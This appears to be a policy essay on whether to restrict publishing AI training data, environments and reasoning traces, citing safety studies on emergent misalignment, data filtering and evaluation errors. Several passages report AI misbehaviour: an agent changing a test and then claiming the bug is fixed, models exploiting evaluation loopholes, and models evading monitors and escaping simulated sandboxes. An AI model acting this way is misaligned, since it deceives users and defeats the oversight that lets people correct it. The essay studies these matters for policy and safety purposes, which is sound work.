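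*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post about the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, reports a less encouraging result. It tested several standard methods for finding the examples responsible for a behaviour. For most behaviours, removing the examples these methods identified worked no better than removing examples at random. The model said "Your feelings are valid" as often as before even after the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of documents, although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern". Refusals were the main exception, which may explain why Goodfire succeeded. Because the data is public, outsiders could find this limit instead of relying on a company's account of its own method.

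### How narrow fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. They named this emergent misalignment. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, but the researchers were able to discover the problem through its paid fine-tuning service.

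Open weights let researchers study when the problem arises. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both seeds.

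Schreiber and Goldstein saved the open models' weights every few steps and found that the misbehaviour appeared late in training. The last copy saved before it appeared had, on average, learned 93% of the coding task, so a developer could often avoid the problem by stopping training early. GPT-4o's intermediate weights weren't available, so they used a much lower learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

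Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked which training examples do the damage. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then estimated the influence of each example m with a standard formula:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here ∇φ is the direction the weights would have to move to change the misbehaviour, ∇ℓₘ is the direction example m pushes them, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A researcher can't compute any of these terms without the weights.

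Removing a random fifth of the examples and retraining barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A developer could use influence scores to clean a dataset, but someone else could use them to make a model worse.

Paulo and colleagues found misalignment in every model they tested, including some with only 1 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, but the two teams used different tests. Paulo and colleagues trained models on bad advice and counted bad answers, while Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code and subtracted the effect of training on harmless code. Another group could settle the matter by running both tests on the same downloadable models.

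Changing the pretraining data doesn't seem to stop narrow fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models pretrained on different data all became misaligned this way, including the ones that had behaved best beforehand. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore keep a model from learning dangerous facts without making its good behaviour more likely to survive fine-tuning.

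Researchers can't use fully open models to study every safety question, because these models are still small. If training on insecure code reliably causes broad misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, researchers can't study that effect in Olmo 3 or the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. They need large open-weight models, whose training data is mostly secret.

### Errors that open models exposed

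Open models also let outsiders check published results. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested models whose developers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Many of those reports relied on the AIME mathematics competition, which has only 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. Repeating a test with a different random seed often changed the score by more than that, and moving the same model to other hardware changed it by up to 8 points.

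The team ran every model ten times on the AIME questions under the same conditions. The table shows some of the models developers trained from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's distilled model, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
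| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the models trained this way, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests. Reinforcement learning did help base models, but imitating reasoning traces gave larger and more dependable gains.

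This kind of checking would also help regulators. A regulator who believed the original Open-RS report would have overestimated how much its recipe helped outsiders, and might have restricted a method that added almost nothing.

Dangerous-capability tests can be misleading too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a public multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. They used harder subsets of the questions instead.

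Open weights also helped researchers investigate the claim that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500 and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a test published after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any question. The Qwen model had evidently seen many MATH-500 questions in training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved reliably only with correct rewards.

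The researchers had to infer this from the model's behaviour because Alibaba hasn't released the training data. With a fully open model, they could have searched the corpus directly.

Mao and colleagues later used OLMo 2's public checkpoints to show that contamination can't be the whole explanation. They replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded answers at random. The best run raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. Memorised questions can't explain that difference, because the training prompts contained no questions. Open models had allowed one group to correct a popular result, and then allowed Mao and colleagues to revise that correction.

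Computer security researchers reached a similar view of openness after decades of argument. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes their consensus that hiding a system's design is a poor main defence, because outsiders find flaws that its makers miss. The comparison supports publishing methods for testing and safeguarding models. It is weaker for methods that make models more capable, because publishing a software flaw lets the owner fix it, but nobody can patch a training recipe that others have copied. Openness also helps only if people look for flaws, and Ai2's faulty preference pairs were public before anyone noticed them.

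### The cost of hidden reasoning

When companies hide their models' full reasoning from competitors, they also hide it from researchers and customers. Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all the tests pass. Its full reasoning might show that it gave up on the bug and changed a test instead, but a user who sees only a summary may have to inspect the code to find out.

Safety testers face a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. If a model's reasoning mentions that a task looks like a test, the tester knows not to put much trust in its good behaviour, but the final answer alone may not reveal this.

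In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. Outsiders who can't see a model's reasoning are in much the same position as that monitor. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, so full traces reveal less than they used to, though it thinks other methods can't yet fully replace the traces.

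Researchers can read complete traces from open-weight models, but those don't explain what a particular closed model did. Companies could show full traces to a few trusted evaluators at little risk, because an evaluator may need only a few hundred. OpenThoughts-Agent, by comparison, used 10,000 traces for a standard experiment. Traces given to every customer are harder to protect, since a competitor could collect them through thousands of accounts.

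### Who would lose access

The largest laboratories would lose least from a restriction on publication because they could keep experimenting on their own models and data. University researchers would lose more. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the team that retested the reasoning models, working mainly in Tübingen, could do this work because other people had put the models online.

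Most small countries have no leading AI laboratory. Switzerland has Apertus, but a country without an open model to study would have to rely on foreign companies or governments to tell it whether a system was safe. Independent evaluators would also suffer, because they need models with known flaws to test their methods before trying them on closed models.

Even a laboratory's own safety staff could lose access at the stricter security levels that RAND describes. Goodfire's experiment needed the preference data, two sets of weights, the training recipe and the evaluation results together, and a compartmentalised laboratory would keep much of that material apart.

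Like the delay to agent builders, these costs would start small and grow as the existing files became outdated. They would also depend on what the restriction covers. None of the main experiments above used agent environments or trajectories, so a rule limited to those would not have affected them. Studies of reward hacking by agents do need environments, and a ban on sharing training methods or pretraining corpora would affect much more research.

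### Vetted access and embedded evaluators

One reply is that approved researchers could keep access while everyone else lost it. This already works for some material. For example, O'Brien and colleagues took their list of suspicious terms from a collection of biology documents that researchers must apply to download. For a single sensitive dataset, an application form takes researchers little effort and may prevent casual misuse.

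Vetting works less well for corrections, because nobody knows in advance who will find a mistake. A committee might approve a university's plan to study data filtering but reject a request from two unknown researchers who think a famous result is exaggerated. Everyone who wanted to repeat the work would also need approval. If companies controlled access, they could turn away critics.

Another response is to place evaluators inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI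 can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators can find problems that outsiders could not discover from published research or open checkpoints such as Olmo's. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by two outside researchers, who found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

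A handful of embedded evaluators can examine only a few questions, and companies can end the arrangement because it is voluntary. Readers also can't repeat an experiment that used confidential data, so they have to trust the evaluators much as they would otherwise have to trust the company. Embedded evaluators are useful for checking what a particular laboratory is doing, but they are a poor substitute for hundreds of groups testing one another's claims.

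Laboratories could also publish some safety results without the details that help others build more capable models. For example, METR could report the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring without explaining how OpenAI trains its agents. But other safety results are themselves advice about training. Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy is to stop training early or lower the learning rate, and O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard is a recipe for choosing pretraining data. If a paper said only that filtering worked, other developers couldn't use the method and critics couldn't check the claim.

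### Alignment methods that raise capability

A supporter of restrictions could answer that some of this lost research would have made AI more dangerous. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach an AI system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a second network learned to give each clip a score r that predicted their choices:

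P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The system then practised to raise its predicted score. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took people less than an hour to make.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same approach, and its release that November started a commercial race. The method was invented to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made AI far more useful and so more profitable to develop.

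How much RLHF accelerated AI depends on what developers would have done without it. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that imitating good examples worked nearly as well at the time, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He has a stake in that conclusion, but his argument fits the other cases of rapid rediscovery.

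According to Ai2 (2026), preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made the model more willing to answer dangerous requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of that change to particular training examples and corrected it while keeping most of the gain in ability. Its method made the model safer and also made it easier for developers to use training that improves capability.

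A regulator couldn't avoid this problem by exempting anything labelled alignment research, because a laboratory could apply that label to almost any improvement in how well a model follows instructions. But a ban on every alignment method that also made models more useful would have covered RLHF, which developers have relied on to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

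## Which publications a restriction could sensibly cover

Any laboratory can call its work alignment research, so a regulator would have to judge publications by their effects. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Counterfactual contribution: how much more can outsiders build because of this release?
2. Specificity: does it help people build agents more than it helps them build permitted tools?
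3. Replaceability: without it, how soon could outsiders make or find an equivalent?
4. Reversibility: can the publisher take it back if it proves harmful?
5. Value: what would safety research and other science lose without it?

A restriction is worth considering only if the release adds a lot, mainly helps agents and would take a long time to replace. The regulator then has to weigh the delay the restriction would cause against the loss to science.

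Whether a decision can be reversed mainly affects when to publish. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later, but can't withdraw it after that. This is a reason to wait briefly when the answers to the other questions are unclear.

### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) examines when publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. These attackers are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it themselves. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they can absorb the knowledge, whether a fix exists and how quickly the fix can spread.

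In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can send every user a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publishing AI research to help defenders less, since much AI misuse exploits people and institutions, which are harder to fix than software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) extends their tentative conclusion to open models, but warns that the balance between helping defenders and helping attackers varies with the model, its use and the parts released.

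An agent that repairs software is useful for defence, even though its recipe doesn't expose a flaw to patch. Most people who download such a recipe probably want to fix bugs.

One reply is that critics of openness often don't consider what was already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies hadn't clearly measured the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

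Another reply concerns who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that a state agency or a rich competitor can often steal, copy or buy a substitute for a withheld model, while small groups of defenders can't. Withholding may then delay the defenders more. If an actor finds substitutes at a constant average rate of λ per year, the capability that publication still adds after t years is

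q·e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that actor. Commey's model is about weights, but the same reasoning fits a method or a dataset. If substitutes take two months to appear on average (λ = 6), only 5% of the original advantage remains after six months. If they take two years (λ = 0.5), 78% remains.

### Measuring what a release adds

A regulator could directly measure how much some releases add to capability before they are published, by training a model on them. In the comparison of training datasets by Ivison and colleagues, training on the Tmax tasks beat training on the best alternative by only 0.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, both within the margin of error. Each training run used eight machines for one or two days. If each machine had eight chips, a run would cost $3,000 to $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour, plus about $3,150 for sandboxes,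 so a regulator could test a new set of tasks for less than $10,000.

The result would hold only for that starting model and the alternatives available at the time. It could also miss a gradual build-up of risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small additions to risk can add up to a large one. For example, if a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10% to what outsiders could do after the previous release, then after ten releases they could do up to 2.6 times as much as at the start.

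Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this problem by judging whole strands of research instead of single papers. They also set aside the excuse that somebody else would publish the same thing. That makes sense for a general rule, because it would bind the other publisher too. A regulator could first decide whether a strand needs control, using what was public on a fixed date as the baseline, and then exempt papers that add little.

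### Seven cases

The table applies the test to seven kinds of publication. It leaves out reversibility because none of them can be reversed. The entries are rough judgments, based partly on how quickly rivals have matched similar releases.

| Publication | Contribution | Specific to agents? | Time to replace | Value for safety and science | Restrict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper with a new reinforcement learning objective | Usually small | No | Weeks or months | Moderate | No |
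| 14,600 terminal environments | Small | Yes | Weeks | Moderate | Not while substitutes are public |
| 200,000 trajectories from open-weight teachers | Depends on which models are available | Yes | Weeks | Moderate | Only if the teachers' weights are also unavailable |
| Exact reasoning traces of a frontier model on offensive security | Large | Mostly | Perhaps half a year | High, but few people need them | Yes |
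| Text corpus of several trillion tokens | Small | No | None, since others exist | Very high | No |
| Infrastructure code with logs of failed runs | Often larger than the paper's | Partly | Months of trial runs | High | No |
| Alignment paper whose method also raises capability | Varies | Usually not | Months | Very high | Rarely |

A new training objective is a few lines of mathematics that helps a theorem prover as much as an agent. It also may not be needed. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which introduced an earlier set of command-line tasks, improved all three models it tested using PPO, an algorithm from 2017, and attributes the gains to the supply of tasks. An objective that made all training ten times cheaper would be the hard case. It would contribute a great deal, but withholding it would hold back permitted tools just as much, so it would fail the test of specificity. A government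 willing to halt most general AI research might restrict it anyway.

Terminal environments are specific to agents but easy to replace. By September 2026, *T1* (2026) was using the original 14,601 Tmax tasks alongside 37,484 from another method and 15,000 of its own, so Tmax supplied only 22% of the total. T1's own tasks also recorded which checks an attempt had passed, while the Tmax verifiers gave only an overall pass or fail. A restriction would make more sense for environments that few people could rebuild, such as a faithful copy of a power company's control system.

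Trajectories from open-weight teachers can be replaced as long as comparable teachers are available. *SWE-Master* (2026) took four existing sets of repair tasks, had MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 attempt each bug three to twelve times, and trained a 32-billion-parameter agent that scored 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Restricting Nvidia's collection would not have prevented this work. But if a regime made such teachers scarce, saved trajectories would become one of the main ways to turn a general model into an agent. The regime would then have to restrict new collections at the same time as the weights, and accept that the old ones would remain in circulation.

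The frontier model's exact traces are the clearest case for restriction. No public source offers the same quality, and a student model learns more from them than from summaries, as OpenAI found for coding and defensive security. Vetted evaluators could still see the few traces they need. Companies already keep them secret, so a legal rule would mainly affect people who repost stolen traces.

Protected reasoning can be stolen. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in early July 2026 and manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, one type of extraction succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even perfect secrecy would help for only a limited time, because open-weight models are months behind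 in cyber skills and anyone can read their full reasoning.

Infrastructure code is easy to overlook because it contains no new ideas. Logs of failed runs can save outsiders more money than an algorithm does, since trial runs and debugging took more than a third of the computing used for SmolLM3. But developers of permitted tools need the same help, and the logs let other scientists see failures that finished papers omit. The infrastructure most specific to agents is the software that runs thousands of sandboxes. Ivison and colleagues built theirs from Slurm and Apptainer, ordinary programs for sharing scientific computers and isolating software, so restricting sandbox software alone would achieve little.

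For the alignment paper, suppose a new method teaches agents to ask before they delete anything, and the same training helps them finish 10% more tasks. The laboratories best placed to use the method to build a much stronger agent could probably have discovered it themselves. Many smaller developers couldn't, and without the paper they would release agents that lack the safeguard. Publishing therefore seems better than withholding in most such cases. If most of the added ability came from a separate ingredient, such as a large private set of tasks, the researchers could publish the safeguard without releasing the tasks.

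### Partial measures

A regulator or laboratory can also limit a publication without banning it, for example by delaying its release. Experts told Axios in *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that researchers could hold back harmful results until a countermeasure was ready, as security researchers do with software flaws.

OpenAI tried a delay with GPT-2. In February 2019 it described the model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In August two students published a replication of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. The delay therefore held back people with enough skill and computing to replicate the model for about six months, and other people for nine. Companies still limit access this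 way. TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) discusses GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as recent examples.

A delay is most useful if defenders do something with the time. Commey gives the probability that they deploy a protection before attackers find a substitute and before the delay ends:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate of deployment per year, λ is the attackers' rate of finding substitutes per year, and τ is the length of the delay in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year delay succeeds only 11% of the time, and an endless delay would barely improve those odds. For most agent recipes, it isn't clear what protection anyone would deploy.

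Laboratories could manage publication delays themselves. Wasil and colleagues suggest review boards that include safety and security staff, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each publication, and private repositories that record the date of every finding. The dated record would let researchers prove that they had a result first, which would remove one reason to publish quickly.

Conferences could also require delays, but their current checks can miss material for training agents. One conference checklist includes a question about safeguards for high-risk releases, with language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on generating environments that train agents to do machine-learning research, marked the question as not applicable. Yet the ability to automate AI research is the first "precursor" trait in the Sanders and Casar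 bill.

Authors or journals could remove training settings from a paper. This would slow small groups most, since they can least afford to search for good values. At the estimated price of a Tmax run, trying 20 combinations would cost $60,000 to $120,000, not counting sandboxes, and less if the builder stopped bad runs early. Settings leak easily because they also appear in the training code. Leaving them out also makes the result harder to check.

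Vetted access keeps a dataset from casual users while letting approved researchers still use it. A university or a hosting company could handle the applications. But one approved person can pass on a copy, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA in 2023 as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce. Vetting therefore suits material that few people want and that loses its value quickly, such as frontier traces.

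A restriction on dangerous subjects would leave most publications unaffected. Dataset developers could apply it with a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for biology. Tmax's 13,565 tasks are spread almost evenly over nine fields, including security, so excluding security would remove about 1,500 tasks. The Prime Intellect collection also includes cybersecurity environments, and its hosts could require people to apply for access to them. Such a restriction would slow the spread of specific harmful skills, but not the spread of agents. Agents would also still gain some of those skills from permitted tasks, since an agent that practises fixing ordinary bugs is likely to get better at finding the ones an attacker could use.

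Hosting rules would require sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove listed files. The sites could comply within hours, which would immediately affect people who depend on easy downloads. But as Kapoor and colleagues note about weights, removing a file from a host stops further downloads and leaves existing copies in place, which users can share directly. Small files are the easiest to share. The teacher-generated text in Nvidia's trajectories takes up about 20 gigabytes, compared with roughly 27 terabytes for Ai2's text corpus. A hosting rule would therefore work best on large corpora, which there is the least reason to restrict.

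### A freeze on all new publication

Suppose that from tomorrow nobody publishes any new AI papers, training data, environments, code or weights. Everything already public stays available, people keep writing ordinary software and websites, and outsiders can't use closed models. A group of competent engineers has 500 H100 chips.

In a year, the chips provide 4.38 million GPU-hours, worth about $8.8 million at $2 an hour. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they perform 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

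| Project | Share of the year's computing |
| --- | --- |
| One run of the Tmax recipe | less than 0.1% |
| Post-training on the scale of INTELLECT-3 | 17% |
| A model like Olmo 3 32B, from raw text to a finished reasoning model | 31% |
| Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 100%, with nothing left for mistakes |

The group would do better to download the strongest open-weight model it can run and spend the year on post-training. It could use the published code to collect new repair tasks from GitHub, have the model write others, and run hundreds of experiments. By the end, it would probably have a software agent somewhat better than the model it downloaded. The gain might be small, because Tmax's tasks hardly improved its strongest starting model. Mercor's 397-billion-parameter model gained 11 points from tasks written by professionals, so the group might gain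 more by writing its own tasks for one kind of work.

After five years, the group could still build everything it could build in the first year, and more if it could still buy chips. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, the same money would buy about seven times as much computing, enough to pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V3 fourteen times in a year.

The group would lose the agents it could have trained with the help of five more years of open research. Suppose that research would have cut the computing needed for a given agent by a factor of 3 each year, while the group's own discoveries cut it by a factor of 1.5. After five years, the group would need 32 times as much computing as without the freeze. An agent that it could otherwise have trained on 500 chips would take 16,000. The group would also have no stronger teachers to learn from, no new public tests to show whether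 its agent was improving, and no outsiders to find faults in its tasks. If the leading laboratories kept working in private, the group almost certainly could not match their agents.

That loss depends heavily on how fast the group can make discoveries alone. Downloaded agents can already write training tasks and run experiments. If they raised the group's own yearly improvement from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 2.5, the shortfall after five years would be a factor of 2.5 instead of 32, and the group would need about 1,250 chips instead of 16,000. A freeze would therefore lose most of its effect if outsiders already had models that could do AI research well.
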